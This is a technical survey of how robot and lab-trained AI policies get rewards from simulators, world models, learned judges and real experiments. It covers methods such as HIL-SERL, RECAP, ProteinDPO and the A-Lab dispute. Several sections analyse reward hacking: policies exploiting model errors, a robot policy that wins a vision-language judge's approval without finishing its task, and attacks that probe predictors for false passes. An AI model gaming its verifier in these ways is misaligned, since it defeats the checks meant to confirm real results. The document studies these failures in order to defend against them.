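The simplest defence is to stop a simulated rollout before its errors accumulate. Suppose that each step has a prediction error of at most ε in total variation, as in the simulation lemma, and that rewards lie between 0 and *R*. After *t* steps, the simulated and real probabilities differ by at most *t*ε. Adding up the possible errors over a rollout of *k* steps without discounting gives

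$$\big|J_{\text{sim}} - J_{\text{real}}\big| \;\leq\; \varepsilon R\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With ε = 0.01 and *R* = 1, the limit is 0.1 for a five-step rollout, or 2% of the highest possible return. For a 40-step rollout, as in World-Gymnast, it is 7.8, or almost 20%.

Ma and colleagues measured how generated video deteriorates with time. Over 40 seconds, the squared pixel error of SVD, a general video model, grew about fivefold, and its frames lost all resemblance to the real scene. Another model always kept the first frame in memory, along with a selection of later ones. Its error started much smaller and grew by about 75%.

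Short rollouts don't suit tasks that give their only reward at the end. If picking up a carrot and putting it on a plate takes 40 steps, every five-step rollout from the beginning earns zero. One remedy is to start some rollouts from recorded images in which the robot already holds the carrot. Another is to add an estimate $\hat V$ of the rewards still to come:

$$\hat J = \sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^k\,\hat V(s_k)$$

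But $\hat V$ is usually another neural network, and the policy can learn to reach states that this network overrates.

### Comparing several models

An ensemble is a set of *N* models trained on the same recordings from different random starting weights. They tend to agree where they have plenty of data and to differ elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a measure of uncertainty. If $f_i$ is the prediction of model *i* and $\bar f$ the average prediction, a common choice is

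$$u(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\lVert f_i(s,a) - \bar f(s,a)\big\rVert^2}$$

Disagreement between models can't reveal an error that they all share. In the toy car example, any number of straight-line models fitted to the same recordings would all predict a stopping distance of 1.6 metres at top speed.

The receptor predictors show how serious this can be. Their designs differ, so they should share fewer mistakes than copies of one network would. Yet their original rejection rates in the table add up to less than 100%, so on average fewer than one of the five rejected a given implausible pair. A majority vote needs three rejections, so it could have caught at most 31% of the pairs, however the rejections overlapped.

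For video world models, an ensemble is also expensive, because every additional model has to generate its own frames.

### A penalty for uncertainty

The uncertainty can also go directly into the reward. The policy then trains on

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a)$$

where λ sets the size of the penalty. Tianhe Yu and colleagues used this formula in MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from recorded data, with an ensemble to supply *u*.

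The simulation lemma explains why this can work. Let ε(*s*,*a*) be the model's true error for a particular state and action. Applying the lemma's argument step by step along a simulated rollout gives

$$J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{sim}}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\big(r_t - \lambda\,\varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{\gamma R}{1-\gamma}$$

If *u* is never smaller than the true error, the real return is at least as high as the penalised return, and a policy can't raise the penalised return by exploiting the model's errors.

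In practice, the guarantee requires too large a penalty. With γ = 0.99 and *R* = 1, λ is 99, so an estimated error of 1% cancels 0.99 of a step's reward, which is almost all of it. Engineers usually give up the guarantee and choose a smaller λ by trial and error. If λ is too small, the policy can still increase its reward through exploits, and if it is too large, the policy stays close to the recorded behavior even where something better is possible. No value of λ helps if the ensemble is confident but wrong, as with the receptors, because *u* is then close to zero.

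A related penalty, used in rbio1, discourages the policy from moving too far from its starting point and needs no estimate of uncertainty. World-Gymnast leaves it out to encourage exploration, so its policy can more easily discover new behaviour but also drift into situations that the video model predicts badly.

### Retraining on fresh data

Unlike the other defences, retraining gives the model new information. The policy runs in the real world, the recordings show where the model's predictions were wrong, and the model trains on those recordings before the policy trains again. In the toy car example, a single run at 6 metres per second would expose the error.

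Sharma and colleagues recorded about 100 real rollouts for each of their four tasks and used them to update the world model. The updated model's video of a drawer opening matched the real one more closely, and a policy trained in it closed the drawer in 95% of real attempts, up from 62%. However, a policy trained in the original model, starting from the first camera image of each test scene, reached 100% on the same task, so the drawer result doesn't show that the new recordings were necessary. That policy did become worse at most of the other tasks.

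*World-VLA-Loop* retrains the world model regularly, adding rollouts from each updated policy to its training data. One round may not be enough, because the next policy can find a different error. Zhang and colleagues needed three rounds before their attacks on the receptor predictors produced almost no new false passes. The false passes in later rounds also looked more like real receptors, so they were harder to recognise. Retraining hardly helped one predictor, ATM-TCR, which still accepted about 20% of the implausible pairs, almost the same as with the simple filters alone.

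Retraining also requires running the policy on the real machine, even though it may have learned to exploit the model. The risk is small for a robot arm closing a drawer, but the toy car has to crash to produce the data that corrects the model.

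## Robots trained on the outcomes of real trials

A policy that trains on a real robot can't exploit errors in a physics engine or a world model. But without a simulator, someone has to find other ways to judge whether an attempt succeeded, reset the scene for the next one, and prevent bad attempts from breaking anything. Real practice is also slow, which is why *RISE* (2026) moves it into a learned world model. The paper describes physical trials as serial and labour-intensive, whereas simulated trials can run in parallel.

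### HIL-SERL: practice with a human coach

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe HIL-SERL, a system for teaching robot arms precise tasks such as inserting a memory card into a motherboard. Each task takes four steps:

1. An operator moves the arm by remote control for about five minutes and records roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure. These train a classifier that judges from camera images whether the task is complete.
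2. The operator gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises and earns a reward only when the classifier detects success.
4. The operator watches and takes over with a 3D mouse when the robot gets stuck or heads for trouble. These corrections become rarer as the policy improves.

The learning algorithm can reuse old data, which matters when every trial costs robot time. It trains a network $Q(s,a)$ to estimate the return that follows action *a* in state *s*, by minimising

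$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - (r + \gamma\,Q(s',a'))\big)^2\Big]$$

where *r* is the reward, *s′* the next state and *a′* the action the current policy would choose there. The policy then shifts toward actions with a higher *Q*. The formula works for any recorded step, whoever chose the action, so half of every training batch can come from the operator's demonstrations and corrections.

Discounting also trains the robot to finish quickly. With γ = 0.99, a success after 50 steps is worth 0.61, and one after 100 steps is worth 0.37.

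| Task | Training | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Time per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 s → 4.8 s |
| Assemble a car dashboard (two arms) | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 s → 8.8 s |
| Fit a timing belt (two arms) | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 s → 7.2 s |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 s → 3.8 s |

Luo and colleagues trained 12 policies in just under 24 hours in total, and each succeeded in all 100 test trials. A policy that fails 3% of the time would still pass 100 trials in a row about one time in 20. For most tasks, the imitation policies used for comparison had the same number of demonstrations and corrections, so the difference in performance comes mainly from practising for a reward.

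The corrections mattered most on the harder tasks. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, the success rate was 48% for the memory card, 0% for the dashboard and 100% for the pan. With neither demonstrations nor corrections, the robot learned none of the three tasks.

The classifier is usually more than 95% accurate on test images, but it checks every frame of an attempt. If a failed attempt lasts 100 frames and each frame has an independent 1% chance of a false pass, about 63% of failed attempts would earn at least one reward. The real share would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, so their errors aren't independent. Luo and colleagues collect extra examples where the classifier makes mistakes.

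The need for resets affected what counted as success. A memory card counted as inserted once it was fully in the slot, before the latches locked, so that the robot could easily pull it out again. For other tasks, a scripted motion or a person reset the scene. A low-level controller kept contact safe while the policy explored, and the computer still booted after the robot had assembled the motherboard.

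### Rewards for each stage of a task

HIL-SERL trains each policy for one task, with little variation in the scene, and Luo and colleagues were unsure whether it would work for much longer tasks. Qiu, Sun and colleagues tested HIL-SERL on four laboratory tasks, such as transferring liquid with a pipette, and it failed at all four (*Keyframe-Guided Structured Rewards for Reinforcement Learning in Long-Horizon Laboratory Robotics*, 2026).

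Their own method divides a task into eight stages. A network uses the first camera images to predict what the scene should look like at each stage, and the robot earns a reward when its current view is similar enough to the next target. Each reward is 30% larger than the one before, and they add up to 10, so the first is 0.42 and the last is 2.63.

After 40 to 60 minutes of practice, the average success rate with stage rewards was 82%, compared with 47% for Hil-ConRFT, which uses the same learning method with a reward only at the end. Hil-ConRFT is a fairer comparison than HIL-SERL, which doesn't start from a pretrained robot policy. Most of the gain came from liquid transfer, where success rose from 10% to 100%. Stage rewards did slightly worse on attaching pipette tips (80% versus 90%).

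Stage rewards also give a policy more to exploit. A robot that completes every stage but the last still receives 7.4 of the 10 points, and a robot could match the target image without having drawn up the liquid.

### RECAP: learning from good and bad attempts

Physical Intelligence extended real-world practice to a large vision-language-action model and to tasks with cloth, cardboard and liquids. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) describe the method, RECAP, in *π∗0.6*. The model first learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many robots. It then practises one task in rounds, sometimes with an operator who takes over to correct mistakes. People rate several aspects of the quality of each attempt, and their ratings are combined into a single label of success or failure.

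RECAP turns that label into a reward for every step. If *T* is the last step of an attempt, then

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t = T \text{ and the attempt succeeded} \\ -C & \text{if } t = T \text{ and it failed} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where *C* is a large constant. The return of a successful attempt is therefore minus the number of steps it took. A second network, the value model *V*, learns to predict the remaining return from the camera images and the instruction. In effect, it estimates how long the robot still needs and how likely it is to fail.

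The value model makes it possible to judge individual actions in a task that lasts several minutes. The advantage of an action compares the value estimates before it and 50 steps later, which is one second on this robot:

$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t)$$

Here $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step *t*. Suppose the value model predicts 3,000 more steps now and 2,930 one second (50 steps) later. The advantage is −50 − 2,930 + 3,000 = +20, because the robot made 70 steps' worth of progress in 50. If the robot fumbles instead and the second estimate is 2,980, the advantage is −30.

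RECAP marks an action as good if its advantage exceeds a threshold, which Amin and colleagues usually set so that about 40% of the new data qualifies. Corrections by the operator always count as good. The policy learns to imitate all the data, including the failures, but with an extra input that labels each action good or bad. When the robot works on its own, this input is always set to "good".

To see why this improves the policy, suppose that 30% of the recorded attempts to pick up a shirt use two hands, and that 80% of these actions are marked good, compared with 20% of the one-handed ones. Two-handed actions then make up 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14) = 63% of the good actions, so the policy now uses two hands 63% of the time. Another round can raise this share further.

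RECAP needs only ordinary imitation training, so unlike FetchMan's method, it doesn't have to compute the probability of each action. Robots trained on the same data with two standard reinforcement learning methods folded far fewer T-shirts and shorts per hour than robots trained with RECAP.

| Task | Time limit | Autonomous attempts | Attempts with corrections | Robot time at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
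| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 600 | 0 | 33 h |
| Fold varied laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 | 102 h |
| Make espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 | 47 h |
| Assemble boxes | 600 s | 1,200 | 720 | 320 h |

The last column is only a rough estimate of robot time, because it counts every attempt at its full time limit and excludes resets.

Compared with the same model before practice, RECAP more than doubled throughput (successful attempts per hour) on the varied laundry and espresso tasks, and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry. Much of the throughput gain must come from faster attempts. If success rises from 80% to 90% and attempts take as long as before, throughput rises by only an eighth.

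Practice with corrections gives the robot new demonstrations as well as rewards, so most of these results don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. The exception is the T-shirts and shorts task, which the robots practised without corrections. Throughput on that task rose by 50% over two rounds. Box assembly improved less steadily. Its throughput fell after the first round, then reached twice its original level after the second.

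In another experiment, RECAP taught the robot to fold a shirt with the collar facing up, and the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The paper's main text says this required no corrections, but the appendix lists 658 attempts with corrections for the same experiment.

The trained policies also ran for long periods, including 13 hours of making espresso. RECAP still depends on people to label outcomes, correct mistakes and reset the scene.

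### RECAP's successors

Several 2026 systems try to reduce this human work or get more from it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) compares three of them:

- **SPIRAL** trains a small policy that adjusts the actions of a larger one, with a reward that depends on the stage of the task.
- **VERITAS** uses a visual critic to steer the robot and to choose which of its attempts to train on. Its developers compared this data with the same amount of human data.
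- **Q-Planning** guides an existing policy with a learned *Q* function. Its tests included five rounds of practice on real robots, with people labelling the outcomes.

*ReF-HIL* (2026) builds on HIL-SERL and changes how the *Q* network learns from actions close to the operator's corrections, so that the robot learns more from each correction.

Having a model label the outcomes would remove one of the largest sources of human work, but the reward would then be only as reliable as the model's labels.

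### How often learned judges are wrong

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 vision-language models as judges on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections. The best, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing gives 0.5. If it misjudged successes and failures at the same rate, and a policy succeeded in 10% of its attempts, only 27% of the attempts Gemini passed would be real successes.

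The models' accuracy as judges depended mainly on what they had to see. They were reliable when the outcome was clear from which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly tasks. A peg that stops just short of its hole looks much like one that is fully inserted. These tasks are also hard to simulate, so switching from a simulator to real trials with a camera judge may replace errors in simulating contact with errors in judging the result.

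When the evidence was unclear, the models tended to label an attempt a success, which is the more harmful error in a training reward. Longer reasoning didn't correct this. Cropping the video to the part that determines the outcome improved the best model by only about 2 points.

Models trained to detect robot failures did worse than nearly all the general ones, and the five that could be compared with the models they were trained from did worse than those models. They had probably learned the peculiarities of one dataset. GPT-4o, which judged World-Gymnast's generated rollouts, scored 0.69 on FailBench, compared with 0.89 in an earlier study that used data from a single source. HIL-SERL's classifiers avoid this problem because they are trained on the same task and cameras they will be used with, but each new task needs a new classifier.

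### Training against a fallible judge

FailBench's recordings come from robots that were not trained to win the judges' approval. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a nut-fitting task in which a policy trained only on a vision-language model's verdicts. The model often reported success too early. The predicted reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task.

Ordinary accuracy figures can miss this because they don't cover the unusual failures that training selects for. Wan and colleagues report that in language models, a weak verifier can produce reward gains that independent judges don't confirm, and that the difference grows as training continues.

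*CriticHack* (2026) takes up the problem in robotics by evaluating visual rewards while robot policies optimise against them.

RECAP is less exposed because its success labels come from people. The value model can still make mistakes, such as scoring a badly folded shirt as nearly finished, and the policy would then learn to repeat the actions that led there. But after each round the value model trains again on new human labels, which may correct the error.

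### Three ways to test a verifier

The easiest way to test a verifier is to compare its verdicts with human labels on a fixed set of attempts, as in FailBench. Wan and colleagues note that a single agreement rate does not show how many errors are false passes, how often the human labels are wrong, or how uncertain the rate is. A verifier that is right on 90 of 100 clips could have a true accuracy from about 84% to 96%. The rate also applies only to the kind of video in the test. One verifier's accuracy differed by eight percentage points between real recordings and world-model videos of the same tasks.

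A more direct way to test a verifier is to train a policy with it and measure how well the policy performs. VERITAS does this in its comparison with human data. The test measures what an engineer wants to know, but it requires a full training run for each verifier, and a poor result may be due to the learning algorithm rather than the verifier.

The third test is to search deliberately for failures that the verifier accepts. The attacks on the receptor predictors did this for biological sequences, but as of July 2026 Wan and colleagues knew of no such search against a learned robot verifier. They propose a simpler check that uses ordinary training. Score the policy before and after training, both with the verifier that supplied its reward and with a panel of verifiers it never trained against, and compute

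$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{panel}}}{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the gain according to the training verifier and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ the gain according to the panel. If the training verifier reports a rise from 30% to 90% and the panel a rise from 30% to 45%, the ratio is 0.25, so the panel confirms only a quarter of the gain.

The panel has to make different mistakes from the training verifier. FailBench suggests this will be difficult with vision-language models, since they share a tendency to classify trials as successful. A force sensor or a person would be a better check for a task that depends on contact.

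Any of these tests can go out of date. Wan and colleagues point out that a correction for a verifier's errors, such as the one SureSim computes from paired trials, applies to the policy that produced the data. After further training, somebody has to measure the errors again.

### What a real trial costs

Published figures from systems in earlier sections allow a rough comparison:

| | Attempts | Total time | Time per attempt |
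|---|---|---|---|
| AutoEval's real test station | About 850 | 24 hours | 102 s |
| Real navigation runs for Habitat | 405 | 40.5 hours | 360 s |
| MolmoBot's simulated demonstrations | 1.7 million | 6,500 processor hours | 14 s |

MolmoBot's simulator took about 14 seconds of graphics processor time to produce a 12-second demonstration, so a single processor was no faster than a real robot. But hundreds of processors can work at once, and nobody has to reset a scene. At AutoEval's rate, one station with a real robot would need 2,000 days to make 1.7 million attempts. Simulators that don't have to produce camera images, such as those for walking robots, are much faster.

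MolmoBot's demonstrations cost one or two cents each. Assuming a robot station costs $10 an hour, including a share of someone's time, an attempt at AutoEval's speed costs 28 cents, or 14 to 28 times as much as a MolmoBot demonstration. This estimate excludes repairs, which can be expensive. Two humanoids broke while ASAP's developers were recording their movements.

Simulation also takes time and money. Li and colleagues report that one full run of the terrain generator Eurekaverse takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors and costs $15 for the language model.

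The number of attempts a robot needs matters as much as the cost of each one. OpenAI's robot hand used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, while a robot trained with HIL-SERL learned to insert a memory card in an hour and a half of real-world practice. The hand learned without human help and had a harder control problem, so these results aren't a fair comparison of simulation and reality. But for one precise task in one place, having a person correct the robot with a 3D mouse may well be cheaper than building an accurate simulation.

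### Starting in simulation and finishing on the robot

Hybrid methods use simulated trials for most of the learning and real trials to correct the simulator's errors. The simplest hybrid starts real practice with a policy trained in simulation, which shortens the wait for the first reward. If the reward is pass/fail and each attempt takes 100 seconds, a policy that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts needs 278 hours on average to get its first reward, while one that succeeds 20% of the time needs about eight minutes. HIL-SERL uses demonstrations to shorten this wait.

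A simulator can also supply a value estimate. Simulation-guided fine-tuning (SGFT) gives the real robot a bonus for reaching states from which the simulated policy did well:

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma V_{\text{sim}}(s_{t+1}) - V_{\text{sim}}(s_t)$$

Suppose $V_{\text{sim}}$ is 0.2 when a peg is far from its hole and 0.6 when it is lined up. The robot then gets a bonus of about 0.4 for lining up the peg, long before it inserts the peg.

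The bonuses largely cancel when added up over a rollout of *T* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\tilde r_t = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t r_t + \gamma^T V_{\text{sim}}(s_T) - V_{\text{sim}}(s_0)$$

If the value at the end of an attempt is set to zero, the total differs from the real return only by $V_{\text{sim}}(s_0)$, which is the same for every policy that starts in the same state. A wrong value estimate can then slow learning, but it can't change which policy is best.

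SGFT gives up some of this protection to learn faster. It looks only a few steps ahead, so its total still includes a value estimate for the last of those steps. If the simulator wrongly assigns a value of 0.9 to a peg jammed in at an angle, the robot may learn to jam it, because the calculation stops before the insertion fails. SimDist, another hybrid, starts from a world model trained in simulation and uses real data to correct the model's predictions of what happens next. It keeps the reward and value estimates from simulation, so the robot could also end up aiming for an overrated state like the jammed peg.

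## Laboratory experiments as the reward

Several companies want to train language models on laboratory results, much as developers already train them on mathematics problems, although laboratory results can be slow to arrive and hard to interpret. A camera can usually show within seconds whether a robot has inserted a memory card, but a chemist who mixes and heats powders may wait a day and then has to work out from an X-ray pattern what formed.

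People use the phrase "learning from experiments" for three different methods:

| Method | Do the model's weights change? | Who chooses the experiments? |
|---|---|---|
| Using results in context | No | The model |
| Training on stored measurements | Yes | Researchers, beforehand |
| Reinforcement learning in the laboratory | Yes | The model, during training |

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's automated laboratory

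Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes how, in 2025, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robot-run laboratories, used GPT-5 to look for a cheaper way to make a protein through cell-free protein synthesis. This technique takes the protein-making machinery out of cells and runs it in a controlled mixture. The test protein glows green, which gives a fast, clear signal.

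GPT-5 designed the mixtures, and robots in Boston made and measured them. The model then took about an hour per cycle to analyse the results and propose the next experiments. In two months, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 different mixtures, or about 600 a day. The cost of the protein fell to about 40% below an earlier benchmark from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford. A saving of that size could come from ingredients that cost 40% less, from 67% more protein for the same money, or from a combination of the two.

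People chose the goal and the test protein, and decided which ingredients GPT-5 could use. They also dealt with its mistakes. When the team offered GPT-5 new ingredients, it added so many that the recipe required a negative amount of water. The technicians ran the experiments anyway, at a slightly larger volume. A carelessly written simulator might have accepted the negative volume and returned a score for it.

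The project shows that a language model can run a long series of useful experiments, but not how much the model's reasoning contributed. The benchmark was an existing recipe, which a conventional search program might also have beaten with 36,000 attempts.

### Whether agents use the results

An agent could do well in such a project by relying on its prior knowledge of biology and ignoring the experimental results. In a 2025 study by Gupta and colleagues, shuffling the results hardly affected the agent's performance, which suggests that it was relying on prior knowledge.

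*Can AI Scientist Agents Learn from Lab-in-the-Loop Feedback?* (Wainrib, Bodinier and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a larger scale. It used a public collection of microscope measurements of cells, each with one gene switched off. The agent had to find genes that affect a particular feature of the cell's appearance, choosing 100 of about 8,000 genes in each of ten rounds. A program looked up each result in the collection. Because no new experiments were needed, it was practical to run 800 campaigns, with ten repetitions for each combination of eight conditions and ten cell features.

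These are the average numbers of hits per campaign, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the language model:

| Method | Hits in 1,000 tests |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 11.0 |
| Conventional optimiser | 19.5 |
| Agent without results | 20.4 |
| Agent with shuffled results | 18.4 |
| Agent with real results | 29.3 |
| Agent with real results, extra cell data and a list of hypotheses | 31.4 |

The paper's headline gain of 53.4% compares the last agent with the one that saw no results. The more important control shuffled the results, keeping the number of hits in each round but assigning them to the wrong genes, and the benefit disappeared. The abstract reports a difference of 13.0 hits between real and shuffled results, but that compares the most elaborate agent with a shuffled version of the simpler one. The simpler agent found 10.9 more hits than its own shuffled version.

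The agent mostly used the results to choose related genes to test. After one hit in a protein complex, it tested the genes for the rest of the complex. The prompt helped by listing the most common first letters of the successful genes' names, since related genes often have similar names. So the experiment shows that the whole system uses feedback, but not that the language model found every pattern by itself. Wainrib and colleagues describe their conventional optimiser as deliberately conservative, so a better one might come closer to the agent's results.

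With the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, real results raised the average only from 20.1 to 21.8 hits. About 45% of the genes this model proposed were not in the collection, and the program replaced them with random ones. Earlier studies may have found no learning partly because their models couldn't follow the instructions well enough to act on what they had learned.

*Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) supports the main result. Hiding which genes were hits made every language model in its tests perform worse. However, the language models all gained less from feedback than AssayFormer, a policy trained specifically to adapt to experimental results, so training can apparently improve this skill.

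### ProteinDPO: training on stored measurements

Researchers can also use a laboratory's old results to update a model's weights. *Aligning protein-generative models to experimental fitness with ProteinDPO* (Widatalla, Borah and colleagues, 2026) used about 660,000 stability measurements of variants of 403 small proteins. It started with ESM-IF1, a network that takes a protein's three-dimensional structure *x* and generates an amino acid sequence *y* to fit it.

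Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), begins with a common objective in reinforcement learning. The model *p* should earn a high reward *r* without moving too far from the original model, $p_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\max_p\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p\,\|\,p_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures the difference between the two models, and β sets the penalty for it. The best possible model, $p^*$, multiplies each sequence's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant *Z*(*x*) so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

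$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

*Z* is too expensive to compute, but it cancels when two sequences for the same structure are compared. If $y_w$ is the more stable variant and $y_l$ the less stable one, training can therefore minimise

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

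where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the difference into a probability. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has doubled the probability of the stable variant and halved that of the unstable one. The model then implies a two-thirds chance that the first is more stable, up from one half before training. DPO never asks for a new experiment, so it avoids the wait for results, but it also can't test its own ideas during training.

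On proteins held out of training, DPO raised the correlation between the model's probabilities and measured stability from 0.55 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on the version. Training the model to imitate only the stabilising variants raised it to 0.59. On FireProt, a separate collection that includes larger proteins, imitation made the predictions slightly worse, while DPO improved the correlation by at least 0.13. Unlike imitation, DPO also learned from the variants that made a protein less stable.

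Widatalla and colleagues then tested the model on a flu protein, hemagglutinin, which vaccines need in a particular unstable shape. The protein has more than 500 positions with 19 alternatives at each, so over 9,500 single changes are possible. They measured the model's top 30 and found that 19 raised the melting temperature by more than 1°C and seven left it nearly unchanged. They then combined changes that had done no harm. Across both rounds, 27 of 45 designs were more stable than the original protein, and the best melted at a temperature 17°C higher. One set of nine changes, designed for a 2004 strain, raised the melting temperature of a 2024 strain by 32°C.

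That is a good result for 45 experiments. But the model could not rank the first 30 variants by stability, and the team measured only changes that ProteinDPO had selected, so the changes that the other models ranked highest might have worked too.

### Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

ProteinDPO was trained on measurements that already existed. Periodic Labs, founded by Liam Fedus (formerly of OpenAI) and Ekin Dogus Cubuk (formerly of Google DeepMind), wants a model to choose the experiments and learn from them. In Cognitive Revolution's interview with the founders, *Training an AI Scientist with Feedback from Reality*, Fedus proposes replacing the automatic graders used for mathematics and code with a physical reward. A model would propose a material, robots would make it, and its measured properties would determine the reward.

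One of the company's targets is a superconductor that works at a higher temperature than any known today. The record at normal pressure is about 135 kelvin (−138°C). Cubuk argues that measured properties are hard for a model to hack. Fedus adds that a laboratory can supply the negative results that scientists rarely publish. The work on ProteinDPO suggests that such results would be valuable.

Periodic's reported results concern a narrower task. In the 2026 conference talk *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Frontier Reinforcement Learning*, Rishabh Agarwal describes training a language model on X-ray patterns from the company's laboratory to predict which crystals a sample contains. Rietveld refinement, a physics-based fitting procedure, then checks whether those crystals would produce the observed pattern and supplies the reward.

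At the start of training, the best of several answers was right about 63% of the time, and the average answer was right less often. Training raised the average to roughly 63% and also raised the best-of-several score. The model therefore seems to have learned to solve some new patterns and to solve more reliably those it could already solve sometimes.

This is reinforcement learning on real laboratory data, but it rewards the model for interpreting an experiment, not for choosing a good one. Agarwal calls generating hypotheses the harder step. In September 2026, Periodic released its first model, Neon, which has about a trillion parameters and also reads X-ray patterns. According to 机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026), Neon beat GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built.

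Lila Sciences' *A New Kind of Scientific Reasoning Model* describes a similar plan, in which a network of automated laboratories would provide rewards in fields from proteins to catalysts. It explains how the training should work but reports no experimental results from it.

A model can already practise choosing experiments in artificial laboratories. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), an agent receives a claim about a treatment, the original data and a budget. It designs a replication, analyses the new data and decides whether the claim holds. A program checks whether the replication fits the budget and whether the decision follows the laboratory's rules. One model's success rate rose from 58% after eight training updates to 72% after 16. Such training usefully rewards sound scientific procedure, but an artificial laboratory can't reveal anything new about nature.

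### Delay, cost and noise

Agarwal's slides name delay as a central problem for laboratory rewards. By the time a result arrives, the model may have changed, so the experiment no longer reflects what it would choose now. A standard correction gives each result a weight *w*, the same ratio of new to old probability that the group-relative update uses. But if the weights vary widely, a few results dominate. The number of fresh results that *N* old ones are worth is roughly

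$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

If each update changes the logarithm of an experiment's probability by an independent, normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 0.1, then after ten updates 1,000 old results are as useful as about 900 fresh ones. That number falls to about 370 after 100 updates and 18 after 400. Training can instead pause until the results arrive, but expensive processors then sit idle.

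The money and time required depend heavily on the experiment. Sim2Reason trained on about 6,400 physics questions. A laboratory version with eight attempts at each question would need about 51,000 experiments. If each needed its own run in Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, where prices start at $39 a run, they would cost $2 million. They would take about three months at the speed of the GPT-5 project. Reinforcement learning on fast, cheap reactions therefore looks feasible. But if every experiment took a day and the laboratory could run ten at once, the same training would take 14 years.

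Noise adds to the cost because experiments have to be repeated. Fedus recalls that published values for one physical property differed by many orders of magnitude. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes biomedical feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy, with each test only partly informative. *Evaluating Instrument-Centered AI Agents for Table-Top Science Experiments* (2026) notes that instruments drift, carry state over from one run to the next, and can't be reset or copied at scale like software.

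Repeating a measurement doesn't help much if all the repeats share an error. This is called a batch effect, and it can come from a new bottle of a chemical or a slightly warmer plate. Suppose yields vary with a standard deviation of 8 points between plates and 5 points within a plate. The average of four repeats on one plate then has a standard error of √(8² + 5²/4) = 8.4 points, compared with √(8²/4 + 5²/4) = 4.7 points if each repeat is on a different plate.

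Group-relative training can remove some batch effects. If all the attempts in a group are on the same plate, subtracting the group's average reward also subtracts the plate's error. If they are on different plates, the model may learn to repeat an experiment that scored well only because of its plate.

### The A-Lab dispute

Even an accurate measurement can produce a false pass if a program misinterprets it. In November 2023, Nathan Szymanski, Gerbrand Ceder and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, had attempted 58 new materials in 17 days and made 41 of them. Computer models predicted which materials should be stable and suggested recipes. Robots mixed and heated the powders, and software identified the products from their X-ray patterns. If too little of the target material had formed, the system tried another recipe.

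In a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, chemists including Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave re-examined the A-Lab's products and concluded that it had discovered no new materials. They found that the automated Rietveld refinement was unreliable and that the predictions ignored disorder, where two elements share the same positions in a crystal at random instead of each having its own. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered materials that chemists already knew.

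The two kinds of crystal are easy to confuse because their strongest X-ray peaks can be nearly identical. X-rays of wavelength λ produce a peak at an angle θ that depends on the spacing *d* between layers of atoms:

$$\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$$

Suppose two metals are mixed at random in layers 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). With a common X-ray wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, the first peak appears at θ = 11.1°. If the metals instead alternate from layer to layer, the structure repeats every 8 ångströms, and an extra peak appears at 5.5°. This peak may be weak if the two metals scatter X-rays similarly. A program that fits the whole diffraction pattern can report a good match to the ordered crystal even though the peak that would prove the order is missing.

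Ceder replied that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. The paper's original title referred to the synthesis of "novel materials", but *A self-learning scientific agent for X-ray diffraction* (2026) cites it under a title that says "inorganic materials" instead.

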